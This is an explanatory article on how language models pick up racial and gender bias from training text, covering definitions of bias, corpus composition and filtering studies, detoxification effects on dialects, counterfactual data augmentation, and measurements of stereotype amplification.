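# Can language models trained on historical text avoid racism and sexism, and is an "unbiased" model possible?

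## What language models learn from text, and what "bias" means

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to predict from enormous amounts of text, including web pages, books, news and discussion forums. This text contains racism and sexism. Some of it is open abuse, but much more is in ordinary sentences about who does which job, or in the adjectives writers use for different people. A model can learn this prejudice along with grammar. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described this danger in the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots".

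### From text to an answer

A language model learns from a body of text called a training corpus, which may contain the sentence "The nurse said she was tired" and thousands like it. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of such corpora as hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The nurse said", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the next word in the corpus is "she", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make "she" slightly more probable after those words. Suppose, for illustration, that the corpus continues this opening with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. The usual training penalty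 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. On average, that penalty is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the ratio in the text, without anyone teaching it a rule about nurses.

Pretraining yields a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Post-training shapes it with example answers, preferences or tasks whose results a program can check. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the people comparing outputs favour "The nurse said they were tired" where nothing indicates the nurse's sex, the model will use such wording more often, at least in sentences like the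 ones they compared.

A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. Examples include "Finish this sentence: The nurse said" and a hidden instruction from the developer to make no assumptions about gender. A prompt gives the model information to work from without changing its parameters.

The nurse example is realistic. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan (2023) reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* that ChatGPT, despite measures against bias, translated two Turkish sentences with that pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

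### Three senses of "bias"

Whether that translation is biased depends on what "biased" means. In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning that a procedure's average estimate differs from the true value. If nine in ten nurses were women, a model would be biased in this sense if it put the share at six in ten, but not if it put it at nine in ten.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in a wider sense, to mean deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is employment in the United States, where women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either departs from a moral norm depends on what the distribution of jobs ought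 to be and how the imbalance came about. Danks and London also describe cases where a developer might deliberately introduce statistical bias to avoid moral bias, for example by training a program that allocates health care on unrepresentative data so that it doesn't perpetuate an unjust state of affairs.

The third sense of bias is the everyday one, prejudice against a group. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) treat prejudice as a special case of a broader, harmless sense used in machine learning, where bias can simply mean the prior information that all learning requires. They examined GloVe, a set of numerical word representations computed from web text, and found that the names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of insects were. The same measurement put European American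 first names closer to pleasant words than African American ones. Distinguishing the prejudice from the harmless association requires knowledge of a society and its history, so they argue that no purely algorithmic procedure can eliminate prejudice. Their argument leaves open that an algorithm could suppress an association once people have decided which associations are harmful. The published version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped "necessarily" from the title.

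The bias at issue here is what researchers call "social bias", a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays social groups that is wrong by some stated standard. In practice, researchers often don't state the standard. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) cites Ghosh and Wilson, who found no working definition of bias in 82% of 189 papers on the subject. Blodgett and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2020 after surveying 146 papers.

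### An accurate program that discriminated

A program can do exactly what its author wanted, with high accuracy, and still discriminate. One of the best-documented cases is older than language models. In the 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants, partly to make the process more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes how the staff member analysed the way human selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors'. By 1982, the program did all the initial selection.

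The application form did not record race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reproduced the selectors' existing bias and added none of its own. The 90–95% correlation measured how closely it matched the selectors' decisions.

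The case also shows that whether people call a result biased depends on the baseline it is compared with. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at neighbouring Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked good by comparison. But according to the editorial, one can infer little from the share of minority students without also knowing their share among applicants, which nobody had recorded.

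Training a program to predict real outcomes instead of copying human decisions does not necessarily remove bias. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) considers a model that predicts which students will succeed at a university. If racism there holds some students back, they will succeed less often, and the model will predict the same for similar students in the next intake. The prediction may be correct, but it reflects how the university treats those students, and if the university uses it to decide whom to admit, it extends the disadvantage.

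*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction that Mitchell and colleagues draw between statistical and societal bias. Statistical bias is a gap between the data and the world as it is, while societal bias is a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. Better data can close the first gap, but identifying the second requires a view about how the world should be.

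### Overt and covert bias

Overt bias is prejudice that a model shows when a group is named, such as stating a stereotype about that group. Covert bias shows through indirect cues such as dialect, first names or word pairings, and it can persist even when the model's open statements are benign. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether women make better nurses than men, but then write ten stories about a tired nurse and make every nurse a woman.

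Psychologists draw a similar line between explicit and implicit bias in people. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that newer models have come to mirror this divide: they often pass standard tests of explicit bias easily but show pervasive bias on tests that don't mention social categories. Implicit bias in a model doesn't require a hidden attitude. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the view that even in humans, implicit bias can arise from ordinary learning about which things occur together. Pretraining is this kind of learning on a very large scale.

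The main way to find either sort of bias is the swap test, which changes only a person's group, or a cue to it, and compares the results. The test was first used on human decision-makers. *Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025) describes how two doctors, Esmail and Everington, applied for 23 British hospital posts some thirty years earlier with pairs of equivalent CVs, one under an English name and one under an Asian name. Both candidates were shortlisted for six posts and neither for eleven. For the other six, only the candidate with the English name was shortlisted. If names made no difference, all six would favour the same name by chance about 3% of the time. In a larger American experiment, summarised by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements and found that applicants with European American names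 were 50% more likely to be offered an interview.

To test a language model, the experimenter swaps words in the prompt. Gallegos and colleagues call the ideal result "invariance", meaning that the outputs for the two versions are identical by some chosen measure. That measure might compare the probabilities of the next word after "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for", or the tone of whole paragraphs. In their example, a model advised a male data engineer on finding useful data sources and a female one on developing technical skills.

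Swap tests are harder to interpret than to run. A first name can hint at social identities other than race or sex. In 2023, Selvam and colleagues showed that small edits that preserve meaning, such as substituting a synonym, can drastically change a model's score on two widely used test sets. Blodgett and colleagues examined four such sets in 2021 and found that nearly half the items were unclear about which stereotype they captured. A score from one test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is or isn't biased.

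### Unequal decisions and demeaning portrayals

Gallegos and colleagues divide the harms of social bias into two types. One type, allocational harm, is the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, such as the interviews at St George's. The discrimination is direct when the decision is based on group membership, and indirect when it is based on a seemingly neutral factor that acts as a proxy for the group.

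Representational harms lie in how a system portrays or serves a group, even if no decision follows. They include slurs and stereotypes, as well as less obvious cases. The phrase "both genders" leaves out non-binary people. A chatbot that answers "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that" presents autism as a misfortune. Software that mistakes African American English for a foreign language works less well for its speakers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a more recent survey, uses similar categories.

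One kind of harm can lead to the other. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters for two fictitious people. It described Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". Both phrases are compliments, and a reader who saw only Kelly's letter would have no reason to object, but an employer filling a management post might prefer Joseph.

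### Where developers can intervene

Debiasing is any change to data, model or prompt meant to reduce social bias. Gallegos and colleagues warn that "debiased" in their survey means only that someone has applied a debiasing technique, whether or not it worked. They sort the techniques by the point at which each one acts.

| Stage | What changes | The nurse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and prompts ("pre-processing") | The training text, or the prompt | Developers add "The nurse said he was tired" to the corpus |
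| Training ("in-training") | The model's parameters | A penalty grows as "she" becomes more probable than "he" |
| Generation ("intra-processing") | How a finished model picks its words | Software raises the probability of "he" or "they" as the sentence forms |
| Rewriting ("post-processing") | The finished output | A second program replaces "she" with "they" |

Changes to data usually rely on lists of words to swap or remove. These lists are incomplete, and mechanical swaps can turn true sentences into false ones. The survey groups prompts with changes to data because both alter a model's inputs and leave its parameters untouched. Early results for prompts were discouraging. In 2022, Borchers and colleagues found that instructions in favour of diversity or gender equality failed to remove bias from outputs.

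At the training stage, somebody has to write the target down explicitly as a formula. One penalty in the survey, from Qian and colleagues in 2019, is the absolute value of log(P(she)/P(he)), averaged over many such word pairs and multiplied by a weight λ. It is zero when the two words are equally probable. With the invented corpus above, ordinary prediction pulls the probability of "she" towards 0.9, while the penalty pulls it towards 0.5. If only these two words compete, the best compromise is 0.7 when λ is 0.2, and exactly 0.5 when λ is 0.4 or more. People choose both λ and the even split. Models can also be trained on human preferences at this stage, and the target is then implicit in the judgments of the people who compare outputs. Further training on a small new dataset can also make a model lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

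Interventions during generation need a way to recognise harmful words, and that method can itself be biased. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that techniques for reducing toxic language could also stop models from producing minority dialects such as African American English. Rewriting a model's output works even when the model's internals are inaccessible, but it can erase relevant details, such as the gender of a nurse whom the text has already introduced as a particular woman.

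Few studies had compared methods across the four stages when the survey appeared in 2024. Bias that developers had reduced in a model's internal representations (the numbers that stand for what it has read) could also reappear when the model was applied to a practical task.

### Two questions

Once someone has set a standard for what counts as prejudice, experiments can show whether a model that learned from prejudiced text can avoid reproducing the prejudice and, if it can do so only partly, what remains.

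Fairness criteria can conflict, so there may be no single unbiased state for a model to reach. Gallegos and colleagues list one criterion that requires "he" and "she" to be equally probable in a neutral context, and another that requires the model's word associations to match those in a reference dataset. If nine in ten nurses in the reference data are women, no model can satisfy both in a neutral sentence about a nurse. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses observed distributions as a descriptive baseline for model outputs, without claiming that the outputs should match them. In English, writing "they" avoids the choice of gender, but translating "I am happy" into French requires choosing between the masculine "heureux" and the feminine "heureuse". *Justice After Identity* (2026) holds that every allegation of bias ultimately relies on some conception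 of justice. If so, even experiments that measure bias depend on values, because someone must first decide which differences count as failures.

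## How prejudice enters the training text, and what filtering does

A sentence reaches a language model only if someone writes it, a website keeps it online, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) finds it, and the developer's filters let it through. Each step leaves out more of some groups' speech than of others'.

### From the writer to the corpus

Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write more than their share of the web. Developers also favour a few sites, which gives the users of those sites even more influence on the training text. OpenAI, for example, built the training corpus of its 2019 model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors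 found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls. Harassment narrows participation further. In several documented cases, Twitter suspended people who had received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed online.

A corpus can hold only what someone has typed or scanned. Written sources overrepresent colonial views, and Bender and colleagues suggest drawing on oral histories to offset this. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report that books supplied about 16% of the text for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), compared with 60% for filtered web pages. They audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers made from an April 2019 web snapshot by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They estimate that 92% of C4's pages date from 2011–2019, so it mostly carries the prejudices of the recent web, unlike the corpora of models trained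 only on old books.

In C4, 51.3% of pages came from servers in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and each of the others had 0.1% or less. Server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since many sites rent space abroad, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Crawlers also tend to miss pages that few others link to. Bender and colleagues give the example of blogs where older people discuss age discrimination.

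Cleaning then cut the English text in the snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. Most of the loss came from rules against things like very short pages, incomplete lines and placeholder text. A list of forbidden words accounted for 42 billion of the tokens removed, and it affected some writers more than others.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender and colleagues argue that a bigger corpus is not necessarily more diverse. If the same people keep posting and their pages keep passing the filters, collecting more text mostly yields more from those people. They also claim that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English-language training data than in the general population. Their evidence for this stronger claim is indirect, because they look at who takes part online and do not count the views themselves.

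Fixed data also fall behind changes in society. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and went back to write about earlier ones. A model trained on an older snapshot would miss that change. Bender and colleagues call this danger "value-lock", meaning that the technology keeps older, less inclusive views in circulation. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough. This is less of a concern now that companies release new models several times a year. But newer data help little when the press ignores a movement or covers it only when a protest turns violent.

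A model trained on such a corpus picks up its dominant views. For instance, Hutchinson and colleagues found that BERT, an early Google language model, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction came up disproportionately often in texts about mental illness.

Finally, nobody can properly audit undocumented training data. Testers can look for bias in a finished model, but they have to know beforehand which groups and forms of prejudice to test for. Their tools are also unreliable. Perspective API, a Google program that scores how toxic a text is, has given higher scores to sentences that merely name a marginalised group. Without a record of the corpus, it is hard to trace a model's prejudice to its source or to tell whether a filter made it worse.

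Bender and colleagues propose budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. They want developers to decide what to put into a corpus, and to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, instead of taking everything and removing the worst. In a public statement in March 2023, Gebru and her co-authors called for regulation that would make developers document and disclose their training data. But when Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports for *What Are They Filtering Out?*, they found that accounts of filtering had become vaguer after an early wave of openness. They list GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports mentioned no strategy for filtering out harmful text.

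In January 2021, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that most of the dangers described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" have little to do with size, since small models learn from prejudiced text too. This seems right about how prejudice gets into a model, though larger corpora are harder to audit. He also objected that the paper assumes a good model reflects the world as its authors think it should be, when reflecting language as people actually use it is at least as defensible a goal. This second objection is a disagreement about values.

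Limiting a corpus to what people can document would also give up some of the improvement that has generally come from larger corpora. Programs can now do part of this documentation. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes one that searches for 97 group terms, such as "Asian" or "blind", excludes uses like "blind date", and labels whether each remaining sentence portrays the group positively, negatively or neutrally. But the program learned its labels from a language model, Mixtral, which may itself be biased, a problem similar to the one with Perspective API.

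### Why text is not a census

People seldom write down what they take for granted. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between text and the world "reporting bias", and it affects some groups more than others. English pronouns often reveal a person's gender even when it has nothing to do with the subject. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues observe in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) that age and religion rarely come up unless they are relevant. A model therefore learns about Muslims mostly from sentences in which being Muslim is relevant to the subject.

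Among the racial and ethnic groups the IBM program covered, white people had the largest share of negative sentences in Common Crawl, at over 20%. Reporting bias is a more likely explanation than hostility toward white people. Writers on the web may leave out that someone is white when they find it unremarkable, and mention it when they report racism. "Supremacist" was one of the words most typical of sentences about white people, while "unarmed" and "brutality" were typical of sentences about Black people.

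How a text portrays a group also depends on who wrote it. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. The share of positive words was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera, a news network based in Qatar. The researchers also gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a model built on one trained on C4. Each question described people from two ethnic groups and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". This match suggests that the text influenced the model's answers, but the researchers could not show this because they did not change the text and retrain the model.

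Text can also describe a group in ways that contradict official figures. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied age because people's real ages are known. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. On the film database IMDb, where celebrities' ages are public, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in their pictures.

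To study text, Guilbeault and colleagues examined the word associations that GPT-2 Large and eight other language models had learned from the internet for 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff". The more closely GPT-2 Large associated a category with men, the more closely it associated it with old age (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation alone doesn't measure how far text departs from reality. The researchers had no census data giving both age and gender for individual occupations, so they used images and broad industries for the direct comparison with real ages.

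In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a model then used in ChatGPT, to write résumés for 54 occupations. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When the model scored nearly 40,000 résumés, greater age raised men's scores more than women's, although young women scored higher than young men. The researchers call this amplification. The résumés do contain an age gap that the American workforce lacks, but the experiment could not show whether that gap was wider than the one in the model's training text, which OpenAI has not published.

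### What filters remove

The *Nature* study criticises companies for relying too heavily on simplistic filtering, according to a summary from Stanford University (2025). A well-known example of a simple filter is C4's blocklist of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which originally served to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. C4 excludes every page that contains any of these words. This removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the tokens, so the lost pages were longer than average.

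Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to occur in discarded pages. They read a small sample of these pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships. In this sample, the list mostly removed pages its users wanted to exclude, but it also removed ordinary writing about gay people.

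By the same team's estimate, the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Afterwards, African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in C4. Given the removal rates, its share before the blocklist was only about 0.1%, so most of the shortage must have arisen earlier, when people wrote the text and crawlers collected it. Some of the shortage may also be measurement error, because the tool that identified dialects was trained on tweets and could have missed African American English in longer, more formal pages.

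Developers can also try to remove abusive language after pretraining, which researchers call "detoxification". In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four such techniques to GPT-2 medium. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and the others steered or selected its output using a program trained on toxic and non-toxic examples. For three of the techniques, the researchers measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts a text better. A perplexity of 62 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were guessing among 62 equally likely tokens at each step.

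Further training to detoxify the model raised its perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English from 62 to 156. On equivalent tweets in African American English, perplexity rose from 193 to 540. It was therefore already about three times higher for African American English before this training, which increased the ratio only slightly, to 3.5. The effect was more uneven for tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One steering technique multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on these tweets, compared with 2.1 on White-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects much further. At the highest setting tested for another technique, perplexity was almost 400 times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English.

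Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that detoxification tools learn from. People paid to label comments often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also mention minorities, so a program can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

Some of the old filters are still worth testing, though GPT-2 itself is long out of date. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven of them, including C4's blocklist, to web pages collected in August 2024. They identified named people in the text, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. In the results below, which cover five of the filters, "post-colonial" also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

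| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A list of slurs (HateBase) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| A toxicity classifier (from the Dolma corpus) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

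The word lists and the toxicity classifier removed sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. Part of this gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in harmful-looking sentences. The two "quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, removed sentences mentioning men more often, and removed far more text overall. People's origin had no consistent effect. The quality filters were poor at removing abuse. The stricter one discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

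Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied words such as "woman" and "transgender" as well as named people. They looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist had flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 76.8% and 48.5%. These percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they don't measure how much of all writing about women or transgender people the blocklist would remove.

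Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so people might agree with the filters more often on ordinary text. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a language model that checks text for harm, identified as toxic or demeaning.

Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that filtering abuse out of pretraining data made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. That could matter for a model used to moderate a forum.

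A more selective approach is to limit how often a corpus portrays each group negatively. Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences from their sample of Common Crawl until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. The word "terrorist" then appeared in sentences about Arab people at 46% of its previous rate, and "racists" in sentences about white people at 18%. Positive associations stayed the same or became slightly more common. However, this method could remove a sentence reporting that three white men assaulted someone while making racist comments, and a corpus without such reports would contain less evidence that racism exists. The researchers did not train a model on the altered text, citing the cost, so the results do not show how one would behave.

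### Swapping gendered words

None of these filters targets sentences like "The nurse said she was tired". To change what a model learns from such sentences, developers have to rewrite them or add others. In a method called counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies each sentence that contains a gendered word and replaces the word in the copy with the other gender's equivalent. If 90 sentences call a nurse "she" and 10 call a nurse "he", the copies add 10 with "she" and 90 with "he", making 100 of each. The split is even whatever the original ratio was.

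Swaps can make a sentence false, as with "She gave birth to twins", or ungrammatical, because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". Görge and colleagues had a person check 100 sentences from a real corpus and found that simple swapping handled only 40% of them correctly. It did even worse with age (23%) and religion (6%), where replacing one group with another usually changes what the sentence is about. A second version used a language model to check grammar and context, which raised the figures to 77%, 78% and 46%. But so few swaps for age and religion passed these checks that the imbalance between groups in those texts fell by less than 10%.

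Görge and colleagues then removed stereotypes from the text about gender, balanced it with swaps, and used it to train three existing models further: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. On several tests, the models showed less bias than before. The researchers also trained the same models on similar text that had not been debiased, a control that many earlier studies had left out. These models showed much of the same improvement. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B did better after training on the unaltered text than on simple swaps. Some of the method's earlier successes may therefore have come from the extra training.

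The balanced text also caused overcorrection. When the models completed sentences about jobs, they became less likely to assume a man for stereotypically male jobs, but their bias towards women grew for stereotypically female ones, possibly because the original text mentioned men about two and a half times as often as women. Balancing the totals makes women more common in general, which weakens the stereotype about engineers but can strengthen the one about nurses.

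Training a finished model a little further is a weak test of how a different original corpus would have changed it. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) came closer by changing the text during pretraining. The researchers used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. They started from a saved copy and repeated a short stretch of pretraining, once with the original text and once with altered text. To make the altered text, they found documents that mentioned jobs for which the model had shown a gender bias and changed all the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender.

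The test used pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model had to say who the pronoun referred to. A biased model answers correctly more often when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job. The altered text narrowed this gap in both the 1-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter model, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. The researchers deliberately changed only the text and repeated each run three times, so this is good evidence that pronouns in the training corpus help cause the bias.

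The intervention was drastic, though. It reversed the stereotypical pronouns in the chosen documents instead of balancing them, and some bias remained. It also covered only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, all early in pretraining, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last through the rest of pretraining on ordinary text.

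## How training turns patterns in text into stereotypes

Changing the pronouns in a training corpus changes the pronouns a model predicts, because pretraining penalizes the model least when its probabilities match the ratios in the corpus. This was true of the nurse sentence, and a short derivation shows that it holds for any opening text.

### The penalty for a wrong guess

Take an opening such as "the engineer said that". Suppose the corpus continues it with the word w a fraction p(w) of the time, and the model gives that word a probability q(w). The average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is:

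L = −Σ p(w) log₂ q(w)

The sum covers every possible next word, and base-2 logarithms make the unit the bit. The loss splits into two terms:

L = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

The first term depends only on the corpus, so training cannot reduce it. The second measures the gap between the model and the corpus. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Setting x = q(w)/p(w) gives Σ p(w) ln [q(w)/p(w)] ≤ Σ q(w) − Σ p(w) = 0, and the second term is the left side with its sign reversed, apart from the unit. It is zero only if q(w) = p(w) for every word, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus exactly.

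Suppose that "he" follows "the engineer said that" 80% of the time and "she" 20%, and ignore all other words.

| Probability the model gives "he" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.722 bits |
| 94% | 0.88 bits |
| 99% | 1.34 bits |
| 100% | Infinite |

An even split raises the loss by 0.278 bits compared with matching the corpus, so training moves the model away from it. Exaggerating the imbalance also raises the loss, and a model that gave "she" zero probability would incur an infinite loss the first time the word appeared. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the imbalance in the text without adding to it.

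The 80/20 split matters most when nothing else indicates the engineer's sex. If an earlier sentence calls the engineer Maria, the corpus will usually continue with "she", and the model minimizes its loss by doing the same. Without such a clue, the model uses a pattern about engineers in general, much as people do when they stereotype. It also extends the pattern to sentences that never appeared in the corpus, because it uses the same parameters in many contexts. A model trained on thousands of sentences about civil and electrical engineers will apply the pattern to a "tidal engineer" even if that phrase was not in its training text.

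A model's output can show a group difference more strongly than its corpus does, which is called amplification. This can happen when software picks words from the model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the engineer remains "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20%. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, giving 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 94% and 6%. If the software always picks the most likely word, every engineer is "he". Developers often lower the temperature to make answers more predictable, and this can strengthen stereotypes even in a model that matches its corpus perfectly.

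### Associations in word vectors

Researchers were measuring how programs pick up associations from text years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes from the words occurring near each word in a corpus. Words that occur near similar words get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

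In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a test based on this measure, called the Word Embedding Association Test. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as European American and African American first names, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

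The effect size is then:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y together)

If d is zero, both sets of names are equally close to pleasant words. The largest possible value is about 2. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test divides the same names into two sets in other ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

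In GloVe, the effect size was 1.41 for the first names and 1.81 for the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family. The researchers also measured how closely 50 occupations were associated with women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with women's actual share of those jobs in the United States. The same calculation recovered both a prejudice about names and a fairly accurate statistic about jobs.

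Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, computed separate word vectors for each decade of the 20th century from American English texts. The gender associations of occupations changed along with women's share of those occupations in census data. Ethnic stereotypes changed too. In the 1910s, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric" and "monstrous". By the 1990s, they included "inhibited" and "passive". The method was the same for every decade, so the change must have come from the texts, though it may partly reflect which kinds of texts survive from each decade.

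A word vector of this kind stays the same wherever the word appears, but a language model computes new numbers for each word based on its context. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) looked for similar associations in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a direction in each model's internal representations that corresponds to gender, then measured where 470 first names lay along it. A name's position correlated with the share of Americans with that name who are women. It also shifted with the job in the sentence, becoming more feminine next to "nurse" and more masculine next to "comedian".

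An and colleagues also inserted different names into the same biographies and asked the models to identify the person's job. For jobs dominated by one gender, the models were right more often when the name matched that gender. But a name's position along the gender direction only weakly predicted the models' answers. Finding an association inside a model is therefore not enough to predict how strongly it will affect the output.

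### From the corpus to the output

Researchers need access to a language model's training corpus to find out whether the model adds to the imbalance in it, but most AI companies keep their corpora secret. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, a 2024 model whose developers had published its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they searched a sample of 100,000 documents for words such as "he" and "her" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were also scarcer in the text than in official US employment figures, so some of the distortion existed before training.

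The researchers then gave the base model 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 continuations of each opening under each of four sampling settings. On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the output than in Dolma. It fell in 21 of 22 sectors, with the largest drop in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points). It rose only in cleaning (2.7 points), a category that included homemakers and housekeepers. The average share of whichever gender was more common rose from about 75% in Dolma to about 85% in the output. Post-training later made women more common in the output than in Dolma.

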